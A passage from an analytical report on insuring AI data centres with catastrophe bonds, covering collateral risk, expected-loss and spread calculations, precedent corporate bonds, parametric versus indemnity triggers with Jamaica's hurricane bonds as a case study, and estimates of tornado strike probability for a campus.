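The rating agency A.M. Best said a replacement for Lehman was unlikely when it explained its downgrades to Insurance Journal (2008). Carillon, which protected the reinsurer Munich Re against US hurricanes, kept paying interest for a while but could not repay all of the principal because the collateral had lost too much value, Artemis reported. Newton Re also defaulted when it matured in January 2011. Some of its investors accepted the collateral securities in place of cash, according to Artemis' *Lehman linked catastrophe bond Newton Re Ltd. defaults on final payment*. Investors who had agreed to take on natural disaster risk therefore lost money because a bank failed.

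Nobody issued a catastrophe bond between September 2008 and January 2009, while the industry worked out safer arrangements for the collateral. Only four deals used a total return swap in 2009, and Artemis' *The death of the total return swap* found none after that. Deals then usually held their collateral in Treasury money market funds, though some used structured notes or repurchase agreements in which a third party looks after the securities.

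If the vehicle behind a data centre bond invested its collateral in the debt of AI companies or data centre developers to earn a higher return, a disaster at the campus could reduce the value of the collateral just when the sponsor needed it.

### How asset-backed securities differ

Data centre developers raise money through asset-backed securities, which are bonds that investors expect to be repaid from the income of a particular asset. For a data centre, that income is usually rent. Many of the industry's bonds, including these, have nothing to do with insurance.

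In March 2026 the developer Yondr raised £532 million in this way, according to Latham & Watkins, the law firm that advised the underwriters (*Latham Advises on Yondr's Inaugural £532 Million Data Center Securitization*, 2026). The notes are backed by a large cloud customer's leases on two data centres in Slough, near London. Yondr used the money to refinance part of the campus.

Both products turn a stream of payments into securities, and both are called securitisation. Yondr could spend the £532 million, but the $1 billion from a catastrophe bond has to stay in the fund. A developer that needs money to build would therefore have to raise it another way, and the bond would add to its costs.

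A disaster would also affect the two groups of investors differently. Holders of asset-backed notes are lenders who need the tenant to keep paying rent. If a tornado destroyed the data centre and the rent stopped, they would want a large insurance payment, and part of it would come from the catastrophe bondholders' principal. The same campus could have both kinds of bond, with the catastrophe bond indirectly protecting the noteholders.

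### Calculating the expected loss

Before investors can judge the spread, they need to know how much of their principal they are likely to lose in an average year. This is the expected loss:

**Expected loss = E[min(max(L − A, 0), C)] / C**

*L* is the damage that the bond covers in a given year, which nobody knows in advance. *A* is the attachment point, here $3 billion, and *C* is the size of the layer, here $1 billion.

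L − A is the damage above the attachment point, and taking the maximum of that and zero means investors pay nothing when the damage is below $3 billion. Taking the minimum of the result and C caps their payment at $1 billion. Damage of $3.4 billion, for example, costs investors $400 million, or 40% of the principal. E is the average over all possible years, weighted by their probability, and dividing by C turns the dollar figure into a share of the principal.

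In practice, the average comes from a computer model that simulates many thousands of years of storms or earthquakes. In this example, the model gives a 1.0% chance each year that damage reaches $3 billion and a 0.6% chance that it reaches $4 billion, which exhausts the layer.

- In 99% of years, investors lose nothing.
- In 0.6% of years, they lose everything.
- In the remaining 0.4% of years, they lose part of their principal. If these losses average half the layer, they add 0.4% × 0.5 = 0.2%.

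The expected loss is 0.6% + 0.2% = 0.8% a year, or $8 million. The assumption about partial losses matters fairly little, because the expected loss must be between 0.6% and 1.0% whatever those losses average. Errors in the two probabilities would matter much more.

Although the expected loss is $8 million a year, investors will almost certainly lose nothing in any given year, and if they do lose something, it will probably be the whole $1 billion. Over the bond's three-year life, the chance of losing any principal is about 3%, and the chance of losing all of it is about 1.8%.

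Across the catastrophe bond market as a whole, expected losses "more or less line up" with what sponsors have recovered, according to William Dubinsky, the chairman of Gallagher Securities, which arranges such bonds (Hintze, 2025, *A Banner Year for Catastrophe Bonds*). That record comes largely from bonds that cover thousands of homes and businesses against hurricanes and earthquakes. It is weaker evidence that the estimate for a single data centre campus would be accurate, because an error in the model would not average out across many properties.

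### What spread the bond might pay

One starting point for the price is Recoletos Re 2026-1, a $200 million bond that Mapfre Re, a Spanish reinsurer, completed in May 2026. It covers damage from hurricanes and tropical storms in every US state except Florida. The protection runs for three years, to June 2029 (Wells, 2026, *Mapfre Re secures $200m US named storm coverage with new cat bond*).

The layer covers losses between $150 million and $350 million, according to Artemis' *Recoletos Re DAC (Series 2026-1)*. The modelled chance of losses reaching it is 2.57% a year, and the expected loss is 1.836%. Investors were offered a spread of 4.25% to 4.75% and accepted 4.25%. The multiple, which is the spread divided by the expected loss, is therefore about 2.3. Mapfre Re pays $8.5 million a year for the protection, and investors' modelled losses average about $3.7 million a year.

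At the same multiple, the data centre bond would pay a spread of about 1.85%, or $18.5 million a year. This is probably too low. Investors tend to want a higher multiple when the expected loss is small, since they are still tying up their money and the model could be wrong. Another method is to use the same margin over expected loss, which is 2.4 percentage points for Recoletos Re. Adding that to the data centre bond's expected loss of 0.8% gives a spread of about 3.2%, or $32 million a year.

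Laurent Rousseau's estimate of at least two percentage points above government bonds is near the bottom of that range. The collateral earns roughly what short-term government debt pays, so the extra two points would have to come from a spread of about 2%. On a $1 billion bond, the sponsor would pay about $20 million a year at that spread, plus fees for the lawyers, the modelling firm and the broker.

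The estimate also suggests how unlikely a loss would have to be. ProgramBusiness reported no expected loss alongside it, but a 2% spread at Recoletos Re's multiple implies an expected loss of about 0.86%, equivalent to losing everything roughly once in 116 years. If a total loss happened once in 50 years instead, the expected loss would be 2%, and investors would on average earn no more than they could from the government debt alone. A two-point spread therefore makes sense only for a layer that a disaster would rarely reach, though Rousseau's "at least" leaves room for a higher spread on a riskier layer.

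### Bonds that companies have issued for their own property

Insurers and reinsurers sponsor most catastrophe bonds, but a few large companies have used them to insure their own buildings. The closest precedents for a data centre bond are the three that Alphabet, Google's parent company, sponsored in 2020 and 2021 to cover California earthquakes.

The first, Phoenician Re 2020-1, raised $237.5 million to cover losses between $1.5 billion and $1.75 billion. Artemis' *Phoenician Re Ltd. (Series 2020-1)* describes the chain of contracts that provided Alphabet's protection. Alphabet bought insurance from its own captive insurer, Imi Assurance, in Hawaii. Imi Assurance bought reinsurance from Hannover Re, which bought protection from Phoenician Re, the Bermuda vehicle that held the investors' money. After an earthquake, the money would pass back along the same chain. Hannover Re's role, known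 as fronting, was to sign the contracts on either side and pass the risk through.

The bond covered property across Alphabet's subsidiaries and did not single out data centres. It could also pay for damage outside California if the same earthquake caused enough damage within the state.

Blackstone, the investment company, sponsored a $250 million bond in 2023 for the buildings its property funds own. The bond had two classes of notes, according to Artemis' *Wrigley Re Ltd. (Series 2023-1)*. Class A covered named storms in the US and Canada, along with earthquakes outside California, and Class B covered earthquakes in California. The warehouse owner Prologis has issued two $95 million earthquake bonds, and the second runs until December 2027, according to Artemis' *Prologis gets new $95m Logistics Re cat bond*. Both companies used a captive and Hannover Re in the same way as Alphabet.

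| Bond | Company | Size | Expected loss | Spread | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenician Re 2020-1 | Alphabet | $237.5 million | 0.33% | 3.0% | 9.0 |
| Phoenician Re 2020-2 | Alphabet | $95 million | 0.25% | 2.9% | 11.7 |
| Phoenician Re 2021-1 | Alphabet | $275.5 million | 0.51% | 2.5% | 4.9 |
| Wrigley Re 2023-1, Class A | Blackstone | $100 million | 0.56% | 6.5% | 11.6 |
| Wrigley Re 2023-1, Class B | Blackstone | $150 million | 1.03% | 7.0% | 6.8 |
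| Logistics Re 2024-1 | Prologis | $95 million | 2.6% | 6.0% | 2.3 |

All of these bonds paid more than 2%, including the four with a lower expected loss than the assumed data centre bond. Rousseau's figure would therefore be cheap by the standards of earlier company bonds. But spreads change a great deal from year to year. Blackstone issued its bond in 2023, when catastrophe bonds were unusually expensive for sponsors, and prices were falling in 2026.

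Alphabet's third bond was riskier than its first two but paid a lower spread. Artemis' *Google's new catastrophe bond to settle at $275.5m* attributes this partly to a general fall in prices and partly to investors' growing familiarity with the company's insurance. The first data centre bond would have no such history, so its sponsor might have to pay extra, though later bonds could be cheaper.

The precedents are less encouraging about size. Alphabet hoped to raise up to $285 million with its third bond but fell slightly short at the price it wanted. Its three bonds totalled $608 million. The market has grown since then, but a $1 billion bond would still be exceptional. The average size in the second quarter of 2026 was $236 million, according to Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026). The only one of the quarter's 48 deals to exceed $1 billion was a $1.5 billion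 bond for State Farm, which insures property across the United States.

None of the company bonds in the table covered just one site, but a portfolio's risk can still be concentrated in a few places. Artemis reported that California accounted for about a quarter of the insured limit under Prologis's first bond but 95% of the expected loss. Putting ten data centres into one bond would likewise do little to spread the risk if two of them accounted for most of it.

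A data centre bond would also have to account for property that changes in value. A campus may have one finished building when investors buy the bond and four by the time it matures, and its owner may replace the chips in between. According to Artemis, the premium on Blackstone's bond adjusts as the risk in the covered portfolio changes. Under a similar arrangement, the owner of a growing campus would pay more as it added buildings. This would solve only part of the problem, because the maximum payout would still be $1 billion unless the sponsor issued more bonds.

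Alphabet, Blackstone and Prologis could all have survived the losses they insured. A developer with a single campus and a large loan is in a weaker position, so the collateral would be more valuable to it. Unlike an ordinary captive, one backed by a catastrophe bond would have up to $1 billion to pay out after a disaster, even if the developer had nothing left. The developer would still have to pay the spread of $20 million or more a year, possibly before the data centre had earned any rent.

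## What event would make the bond pay

The $1 billion bond in the earlier example covers the part of a campus's damage costs between $3 billion and $4 billion. It can't pay until someone works out the cost of the damage, which may take months or years. The sponsor could get its money sooner by tying the payment to something easier to measure, such as ground shaking, but that measurement may not match the damage.

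### Four kinds of trigger

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, divides triggers into indemnity triggers, which depend on the sponsor's actual losses, and several kinds that do not. A bond with an indemnity trigger, such as the $1 billion bond in the example, works like ordinary reinsurance.

A parametric bond pays according to a physical measurement of the disaster, such as a hurricane's air pressure or the strength of shaking at a named place. An industry-loss bond, such as the Mariah Re tornado bond, pays according to the total that all insurers lose in a region.

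With a modelled-loss trigger, the contract includes a list of the sponsor's property and a computer model. After a disaster, a modelling firm enters the storm's track or the earthquake's shaking into the model, and the bond pays according to the damage it calculates. Hybrid bonds combine two triggers.

| Trigger | Time to payment | What the parties might dispute | Whether preventing damage lowers the payment | Basis risk for one site |
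|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indemnity | months or years | the cause and size of the loss | yes | little or none |
| Parametric | days to about two months | which reading counts | no | high |
| Industry loss | often months | how to calculate the industry's total | hardly at all | very high |
| Modelled loss | after the model run | the data entered into the model | only if the model allows for it | moderate |

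Basis risk is the risk that the payment differs from the sponsor's loss. For one disaster, using the same symbols as the expected loss formula, the difference is:

**Difference = P − min(max(L − A, 0), C)**

*P* is what the bond pays, and the rest of the expression is the damage that falls within the layer. A negative result means the bond has paid the sponsor too little to cover that damage, and a positive one means investors have paid for damage that did not happen. With an indemnity trigger, the result is zero by design, but only for the sponsor. If the sponsor is a reinsurer, the payment matches the reinsurer's loss but may not cover the lender's.

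Wharton's *Cat Bond Primer* (2021) explains that an indemnity bond is slow to pay because the sponsor has to report its losses and someone has to verify them. Indemnity bonds also leave more room for dispute. The reinsurer Gen Re notes that the parties must agree on what counts as one event, how long losses can accumulate, and what happens when several perils are involved. A hurricane that tears off a roof and then floods the building raises all of these questions.

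Indemnity triggers also create moral hazard, meaning that a protected party has less reason to avoid or limit a loss. The OECD's example is an insurer that settles claims carelessly because investors are paying. A parametric bond avoids this because the payment is the same however careful the sponsor is.

Sponsors can reduce the problem without giving up indemnity cover. Cape Lookout Re, a 2025 bond that protects a North Carolina insurer against named storms, includes a feature that encourages work to reduce damage before a disaster. According to the risk managers' association GARP (2025), it was the first catastrophe bond with such a feature, after several failed attempts.

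### Why the first bond might be parametric

Sources who spoke to Insurance Insider ILS expected the first data centre bond to be parametric, although such bonds made up only about 5% of the market's issuance over the previous ten years. Adil Imani of the modelling firm Verisk told the publication that parametric bonds were a good starting point because they would let fund managers "build confidence in the modelled loss outputs", including those for a data centre's contents.

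To price an indemnity bond against tornadoes, investors need to estimate how often a tornado will hit the campus, how much it will destroy and what that property will be worth. For a parametric bond, they need only the first estimate, which is a large advantage when the property includes chips that are hard to value. But the sponsor still has to make the other two estimates, and if it gets them wrong, the bond will pay too little or at the wrong time.

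Parametric contracts also pay quickly, which particularly helps a borrower with no rent coming in. Kurt Cripps of the broker Augment Risk said in Artemis' *Delineation between UNL and parametric triggers fundamental to unlocking ILS growth* that collateralised ones pay within 24 hours to 60 days. He added that parametric markets could not yet offer limits as large as those of traditional insurance, which is a problem for anyone trying to raise $1 billion.

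Willard (2026), in *Standardised parametric triggers & portfolio aggregation to drive ILS into digital infrastructure*, reports that the consultancy Oliver Wyman wants to bring more investors into digital infrastructure by combining standardised parametric triggers with portfolios of several sites. Standard terms would make bonds easier to compare and trade, but would fit each campus less closely. A portfolio would do little to cancel out the mismatches between payouts and losses, because its sites will rarely suffer more than one serious disaster during a three-year bond.

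Richard Pennay of Aon Securities saw "no reason" why the market could not provide indemnity cover for data centres, as long as the deals were well structured and modelled. Investors already know indemnity triggers well. About 43% of the bonds studied in *Unveiling Nonlinear Dynamics in Catastrophe Bond Pricing* (2024) use one, more than any other type of trigger. Investors still lack experience of data centres, but some of Insurance Insider ILS's sources thought indemnity bonds could follow once they had it.

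### Three difficult disasters

Suppose the sponsor could choose between the indemnity bond in the example and a simple parametric bond of the same size. The parametric bond pays the full $1 billion if a tornado crosses the campus boundary, ground acceleration on the site reaches 0.4 g (40% of the acceleration due to gravity), or floodwater there reaches half a metre. These thresholds and the damage figures below are illustrative.

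| Disaster | Damage | Indemnity bond pays | Parametric bond pays | Difference for the parametric bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado passes between buildings | $400 million | nothing | $1 billion | +$1 billion |
| Shaking of 0.25 g ruins chips | $3.6 billion | $600 million | nothing | −$600 million |
| One metre of water, equipment raised | $100 million | nothing | $1 billion | +$1 billion |

Investors in the parametric bond can lose all their principal even if a tornado crosses open ground and damages little except fences, cladding and some cooling equipment. Requiring a minimum tornado rating would help less than it appears, because the US National Weather Service assigns ratings largely by surveying the damage, so a violent tornado that hit few structures might get a low rating. A better trigger would measure how close the track came to each building, or run that track through a model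 of the site.

The earthquake is a worse case for the sponsor. The walls stand, but server racks fall and the shaking ruins the chips inside them. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 g would make the bond pay, but weaker shaking is more common, so investors would expect more frequent losses and want a higher spread. A modelled-loss trigger would work only if the model treated the chips as more fragile than the building. Even the indemnity bond would pay nothing if the underlying insurance excluded the chips, as construction policies often do.

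In the flood scenario, the loss is small because the owner has put the equipment above the waterline. Insurance Insider ILS's sources said that raising chips by a few inches could materially reduce flood exposure. Under the parametric bond, the sponsor still receives $1 billion, so the owner's precautions don't reduce investors' loss. Under the indemnity bond, the precautions save investors from a loss, but the sponsor benefits only if investors accept a lower spread in return.

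A sponsor could soften these results with a bond that pays in steps, for example 30% of the principal at 0.25 g and all of it at 0.4 g. The sponsor could also cap the payment at its actual loss. The cap would prevent a windfall after the tornado or the flood but would bring back the slow process of verifying claims.

### Jamaica's bond in two hurricanes

Jamaica's parametric trigger has had two real tests. In 2024 the World Bank issued a $150 million bond to protect the country against named storms over four hurricane seasons. The bond's terms divided the island and the surrounding sea into 19 boxes, each with its own pressure threshold, and the bond would pay if the centre of a storm entered a box with a central pressure at or below that threshold. The payment would rise from 30% of the principal to 100% as pressure fell, because lower pressure generally means a stronger hurricane, according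 to Artemis' *IBRD CAR Jamaica 2024*.

The bond paid nothing for Hurricane Beryl. The storm passed 15 to 20 nautical miles south of Jamaica's coast on 3 July 2024, according to the official US report on it, *Hurricane Beryl* (Beven, Fritz and Alaka, 2025). It caused damage and losses of J$32.2 billion (roughly US$200 million), or 1.1% of Jamaica's GDP, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Hurricane Beryl blows July-Sept growth* (2024).

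Artemis' *Jamaica battered by hurricane Beryl, but IBRD catastrophe bond appears safe* gives an early estimate of how close the bond came to paying. The storm's pressure was about 959 millibars when it was nearest the island, but the two boxes it entered required 950 and 940 or lower for a payout. The next-closest box had a threshold of 960, so Jamaica would have received at least $45 million if the storm's centre had entered that box at the same pressure.

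Robert Muir-Wood of the modelling and rating firm Moody's said in Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond* (2024) that the storm came even closer to triggering the bond, with the pressure "one or two millibars too high in one or two zones". His account does not match Artemis' preliminary figures, but both suggest that a small change in the storm would have made the bond pay.

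Jamaica did receive a payout for Beryl from the Caribbean Catastrophe Risk Insurance Facility, a regional insurer for governments that uses a model to estimate the losses from each storm. CCRIF (2024) puts the final payout for wind and storm surge at $16.6 million, and a separate policy for heavy rain brought the total to about $26.6 million. The modelled-loss trigger therefore paid for damage that did not lead to a payout under the pressure grid.

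Writing for a group of climate-vulnerable countries, Ahmed and Rambarran (2024) argued in *World Bank Should Course-Correct for More Flexible Cat Bond Trigger Conditions* that the rigid thresholds protected investors at Jamaica's expense. They suggested combining measurements with "soft" triggers that involve judgement, such as a declaration of emergency. Investors would be wary of such triggers because the government that declared the emergency would also receive the money.

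Michael Bennett of the World Bank defended the bond in Fortune, saying it was for rare, extreme disasters and had clear terms: "The parameter isn't the fine print, it is the print." Conor Meenan of the Centre for Disaster Protection, which advises on disaster finance, thought Jamaica's other funds were enough for Beryl, according to Artemis' *Jamaica’s disaster insurance funds sufficient for Beryl despite no cat bond payout*. This is a fair defence of a bond that was only one part of a country's protection, but a developer with a single campus and few other assets could not as easily absorb the losses from a disaster that narrowly failed to trigger its bond.

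Hurricane Melissa was an easier test. It made landfall on 28 October 2025 with winds of 185 mph and a central pressure of 892 millibars, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Tropical Cyclone Update* (2025). The modelling firm AIR Worldwide checked the agency's pressure and track data against the contract and found that Jamaica was owed the full $150 million, as the World Bank (2025) announced on 7 November. *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (World Bank, 2026) reports that the firm confirmed this nine days after landfall. Jamaica had the money by December, according to *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid* by the actuary Xuan You.

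| | Beryl, 2024 | Melissa, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Damage and losses | about $200 million | $12.2 billion |
| Catastrophe bond | nothing | $150 million |
| Regional facility | about $27 million | about $92 million |
| Share of losses covered by the two | about 13% | about 2% |

The Jamaica Observer (2026) put Melissa's cost at 56.7% of the previous year's GDP, and the World Bank (2025) reported the regional facility's payments. The bond paid quickly and in full after Melissa, but the bond and the facility together covered a smaller share of the losses than the facility alone had covered after Beryl. Fixing the trigger would not have helped, because the bond's limit was small compared with the damage. A $1 billion bond on a $20 billion campus would have a similar weakness.

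Jamaica's new $200 million bond, issued in May 2026, still uses the pressure grid. Its modelled chance of a payment is 3.86% a year, up from 2.34% for the 2024 bond. The new bond may pay more readily, but the World Bank also changed modelling firms, so part of the increase could come from the change of model.

### Sensors on the campus

One fund manager suggested to Insurance Insider ILS that a data centre bond could use the site's own sensors, instead of US government instruments farther away, to measure ground acceleration in an earthquake or a tornado's track within the campus. This would help a lot with tornadoes, because they can destroy one building and spare the next, and a weather station 10 miles away might record nothing unusual.

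Better sensors would solve only some of the problems in the examples above. An instrument under the server hall could measure the shaking perfectly at 0.25 g, and the bond would still pay nothing because the threshold is set too high. Measuring the disaster more accurately does not improve the estimate of how much damage a given amount of wind or shaking will cause.

The proposal also leaves open who would own the sensors. Jamaica and its investors relied on the National Hurricane Center, which had no stake in the bond. If the data centre's owner controlled the sensors, it would be supplying the evidence for a payment that might benefit it. A third party could own and calibrate the sensors, and an independent modelling firm could decide what the readings meant, as AIR did for Jamaica.

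Investors would want to compare the readings with other evidence. A real earthquake would also appear on the nearest government seismometers, while a passing lorry, a faulty instrument or someone striking the sensor would not. Radar and a ground survey could confirm a tornado's track.

The sensors would also have to survive the disaster or send their readings off site before it destroyed them. The contract would need a rule for sensors that stop transmitting. If it treated a lost signal as a direct hit, a power failure might cost investors $1 billion. If it ignored lost signals, the most violent tornadoes might never trigger the bond. Several sealed sensors with their own batteries would make a complete loss of readings less likely, and government data could serve as a backup.

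Even neutral experts revise their estimates of a storm's strength. Artemis reported sustained winds of 140 mph as Beryl approached Jamaica and 125 mph some hours later, but the official report, first published six months after the storm, put the winds at about 105 to 110 mph as it passed the island. The payout from a bond based on wind speed could have depended on which estimate the contract used. Jamaica's bond used a file of pressure and track data that was available quickly, while some older bonds waited weeks for a version that forecasters might revise.

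Insurance Insider ILS reported that market sources in the debate over Hurricane Beryl agreed that more refined parametric triggers could be useful but might cost more.

### What the trigger does to the price

Parametric bonds have paid investors an average of 2.4 times their expected loss, compared with 3.2 times for indemnity bonds, according to Insurance Insider ILS. But the average for parametric bonds covering US perils other than earthquake is 3.5. The example data centre bond has an expected loss of 0.8% a year, so it would cost the sponsor about 1.9% a year at a multiple of 2.4 and 2.8% at a multiple of 3.5.

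| Multiple | Spread | Yearly cost on $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4, all parametric bonds | 1.92% | $19.2 million |
| 3.2, indemnity bonds | 2.56% | $25.6 million |
| 3.5, parametric bonds on US perils other than earthquake | 2.8% | $28 million |

Earthquake bonds lower the average multiple for parametric bonds. Many investors already hold a lot of hurricane risk and will accept a lower return on a bond that depends on something else. They include European funds under the UCITS rules, which require a certain proportion of diversifying investments. The low multiple partly reflects this demand for earthquake risk, so a sponsor could not expect the same multiple on a tornado bond just by choosing a parametric trigger. The higher figure of 3.5 is more relevant to tornadoes, but it is probably based on few deals because parametric bonds are a small part of the market.

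How analysts average multiples also matters. Alphabet's second bond and Prologis's bond, each for $95 million, had multiples of 11.7 and 2.3, so their simple average is 7.0. Dividing the bonds' combined spread by their combined expected loss gives only 3.1, because the Alphabet bond's tiny expected loss then has less effect.

The same thing happens in the data used by *Unveiling Nonlinear Dynamics in Catastrophe Bond Pricing*. Its indemnity bonds have an average spread of 6.78% and an average expected loss of 2.19%. Dividing the first by the second gives a multiple of about 3.1, but the average of the bonds' individual multiples is 7.6. The indemnity bonds also had lower expected losses, on average, than the other bonds, so their higher multiples may partly reflect the risk level of the layers they cover rather than the trigger.

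Jamaica's bonds show how much prices can change when the type of trigger stays the same. Artemis reported that the 2021 bond had an expected loss of 1.52% and a spread of 4.4%, or 2.9 times the expected loss. That multiple rose to 4.7 in 2024, then fell to 2.7 in 2026, a few months after Hurricane Melissa wiped out the previous investors' principal. The new bond's higher expected loss accounts for some of the fall.

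Insurance Insider ILS attributed the 3.5 average partly to concerns about basis risk. This risk affects investors too, because they can lose their principal on a parametric bond when the sponsor has lost almost nothing. A sponsor that chose a parametric trigger for tornadoes might therefore pay more than it would for indemnity cover, and still risk receiving nothing after a serious loss. The main advantage would be getting any payment within weeks.

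## How likely a natural disaster is to destroy a data centre

The price of a data centre bond depends on how often investors are likely to lose money, whichever trigger it uses. The $1 billion example bond was based on an assumed 1% chance each year that a disaster would do at least $3 billion of damage to one campus. Tornado records suggest that the chance from tornadoes alone is much lower at a typical inland site. How much damage a tornado would do if it hit is less certain, because insurers have little experience of buildings full of AI chips.

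### How a catastrophe model estimates the loss

A catastrophe model combines four kinds of information. Suppose it simulates a tornado that crosses one of the $5 billion buildings on the example campus. The damage percentages below are illustrative.

1. **Hazard.** The model contains a catalogue of simulated disasters, each with a location, a size and a strength. This tornado crosses the building with winds of 130 mph.
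2. **Exposed property.** The insurer supplies a list of what stands where and what it is worth. Here the structure is worth $1.5 billion and the contents $3.5 billion.
3. **Vulnerability.** Damage curves convert wind speed into a share of value lost. At 130 mph, the structure loses 30% of its value and the contents lose 60%, for a total of $2.55 billion.
4. **Contract terms.** The bond starts to pay at $3 billion, so investors lose nothing.

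The modelling firm repeats these steps for every disaster in the catalogue, then averages the results to get the expected loss. An error in one damage curve can change whether the bond pays out. If the contents had lost 80% of their value instead of 60%, the damage would have come to $3.25 billion and investors would have lost $250 million.

The hazard catalogue is less reliable for tornadoes and hail than for hurricanes. Insurance Business' *Why your carrier's storm model vintage matters at renewal* explains that severe convective storms are very localised, develop quickly and differ from one another, so past storms are a poor guide to future ones. The modelling firm KCC considers it unreliable to extrapolate from past storms, and Moody's has reached a similar conclusion. KCC's model instead simulates the physics of the atmosphere, using more than 30 gigabytes of satellite, radar and weather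 data a day.

Property data can be poor too. Verisk's *New resource provides building-level information* warns that insurers may be working from incomplete or inconsistent location data. Verisk sells a database of more than 2,500 US data centres to address this. According to Verisk's *US Data Center Exposure Database*, the records include each building's outline, construction type, power capacity and backup cooling. The insurer still has to supply the replacement value, which is the hardest figure to estimate when most of it is in chips.

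Vulnerability is probably the weakest part of the estimate, because modellers normally check their damage curves against past claims, and few of the new giant campuses have been running long enough to have any. The storm model in Verisk's *Severe thunderstorms* treats hail, tornadoes and straight-line winds separately and estimates damage by building component. This should suit data centres, where a storm could wreck the outdoor cooling equipment and leave the walls standing.

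### What the exposure studies measured

Several insurers have published figures for the share of data centres in places prone to natural disasters. Swiss Re combined its hazard maps with US Department of Energy data on existing and planned capacity in each county. MS Amlin, a Lloyd's insurer, classified more than 670 US projects by state, according to Insurance Business' *$670 billion in planned US data centers face high storm risk*. Allianz Commercial looked at capacity worldwide.

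| Study | What counts as exposed | Share exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss Re, tornadoes | a zone with at least three days a year of EF1 or stronger tornadoes | about 40% of US capacity |
| Swiss Re, hail | a zone with at least three days a year of large hail | over a quarter of US capacity |
| MS Amlin, storms | a state with a high risk of tornadoes, large hail and damaging winds | 51% of projects, worth $670 billion |
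| MS Amlin, hurricanes | a state with a high risk of hurricanes | 21% of projects, worth about $340 billion |
| MS Amlin, earthquakes | a state with a high risk of earthquakes | 3% of projects, worth $12 billion |
| Allianz | an area with a heightened risk of natural catastrophe | 79% of global capacity |

EF1, the second-lowest rating on the Enhanced Fujita scale of EF0 to EF5, corresponds to estimated winds of 86 to 110 mph. Swiss Re concludes that such a tornado is "not improbable during a policy term". This is true for the zone as a whole, but a tornado is much less likely to hit a particular campus, which takes up a tiny part of the zone.

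A tornado is far more likely to strike somewhere in a region than to strike a particular data centre there. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tornado Climatology of the Contiguous United States* (2007) covers tornadoes from 1950 to August 2003. Its figures imply that an area of about 25,000 km² in the central United States produces three tornadoes a year above the lowest rating. A campus 2 km square covers 4 km², or about one six-thousandth of that area.

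MS Amlin's categories are even broader, since a site in the least stormy part of a stormy state counts as high-risk. The Allianz figure covers many hazards. In the same study, Allianz puts 54% of global capacity in areas of chronic heat and drought, which can restrict cooling but would not destroy a building. All three studies are useful for deciding where to look more closely, but none estimates the chance that a particular site will suffer a total loss.

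National storm losses are also a poor guide to this risk. Severe convective storms have caused $794 billion of insured losses worldwide since 2000, according to Aon research reported in the trade magazine Global Reinsurance. Insurance Insider ILS, also citing Aon, wrongly gave that amount as the total for 2020 to 2025. Aon's *Severe Convective Storms Now the Costliest Insured Peril of the 21st Century* (2026) ranks perils by insured losses over the century so far. A total of $794 billion over six years would average $132 billion a year, more than the $127 billion that all natural disasters cost insurers in 2025.

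The corrected total is about $31 billion a year. Much of it comes from frequent, medium-sized storms that damage many ordinary properties, so it is of little use for estimating the risk to one large site.

### The chance that a tornado hits a campus

The chance that a tornado hits a data centre can be roughly estimated from the number of tornadoes, the size of their paths and the size of the site. Suppose an area of a million square kilometres has 10 strong tornadoes a year, each leaving a path 20 km long and 0.4 km wide. Each path covers 8 km², so together they cover 80 km² a year. The chance that a given point lies in one of them is therefore 80 in a million each year, or once in 12,500 years on average.

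A campus is much easier to hit than a point, because a tornado only has to clip one corner. If the site and the path are both convex shapes, such as rectangles, and tornadoes can come from any direction, the average strike area is:

**Strike area = site area + path area + (site perimeter × path perimeter) / 2π**

The strike area is the area in which the centre of a tornado's path could fall and the path would still touch the site. A campus 2 km square has an area of 4 km² and a perimeter of 8 km, and the path has an area of 8 km² and a perimeter of 40.8 km. The strike area is therefore 4 + 8 + (8 × 40.8) / 2π, or about 64 km². With 10 tornadoes a year per million square kilometres, the chance of a strike is about 0.00064 a year, or about once in 1,600 years.

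The last term accounts for 52 of the 64 km². It depends mainly on the length of the tornado's path and the width of the campus, so the tornado's width makes little difference to the chance of a strike. The *ASCE 7-22 Tornado Loads Briefing* (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency, also states that the probability of a strike rises with the area of the building or site.

The assumed tornadoes are realistic. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's counts put the average for the contiguous United States at just under 10 tornadoes a year per million square kilometres rated F3 or higher on the original Fujita scale, and the rate in the central region at nearly twice that. A path of 20 km by 0.4 km is about average in that region for a tornado rated F4, the second-highest category, so it is large for an F3. A campus in tornado country might therefore be hit by a strong tornado about once every 800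 to 900 years.

Weaker tornadoes are more common. The Commission estimates the chance that a tornado of any strength will hit a given point in the central region at 0.000358 a year. For a building, it adds a second term, equal to the building's width multiplied by the total length of all tornado paths. For a site 2 km wide, this method gives about 0.3% a year. *Uncertainty factors in wind hazard analysis for tornado probabilistic risk assessment* (Fujiwara, Nohara and colleagues, 2024) includes two further terms for the ends of the path, which would raise the figure somewhat for a site this large.

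Even if every strong tornado that touched the campus caused $3 billion of damage, the chance of losing money on the example bond would be 0.064% a year, or up to about 0.13% in the central region, rather than the assumed 1%. Hurricanes, earthquakes or floods could raise the chance to 1% at some sites, but a bond that covered only tornadoes at one inland campus would probably be much safer than the example.

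If an insurer covered 100 such campuses, far enough apart for their risks to be independent, the chance that a strong tornado would hit at least one would be 6% each year and 47% over ten years.

### Whether one tornado could destroy a $30 billion facility

John Seo of Fermat Capital said that "a single tornado can take out a $30 billion facility", according to Artemis. This is physically possible, but total destruction would require an unusual combination of events.

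The tornado would first have to cover the whole campus, and a path 0.4 km wide cannot cover a site 2 km across. A strike would cover an average of 0.5 km², or one-eighth of the site (site area times path area, divided by strike area: 4 × 8 / 64). Some tornadoes are wider, but only 125 of about 37,000 central-region records that give a width exceed 5,000 feet (1.5 km).

However, the value may be packed into a much smaller area. If the whole facility fitted into a square 0.5 km across, the chance of a tornado strike would fall to about 0.0002 a year, but the path of a tornado that hit would cover 38% of the site on average and could cover most of it in the worst case. A compact campus is therefore less likely to be hit but more likely to lose everything if it is. The layout also affects the risk, because four buildings in a row could all lie in the path of one tornado.

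The winds would also have to be strong enough to destroy each building. A tornado's rating reflects its worst damage, but the winds along most of its path are much weaker, as the Commission's estimates for F4 tornadoes illustrate.

| Estimated wind speed | Share of an F4 tornado's path |
|---|---|
| 65 to 85 mph | 54.3% |
| 86 to 110 mph | 23.8% |
| 111 to 135 mph | 13.1% |
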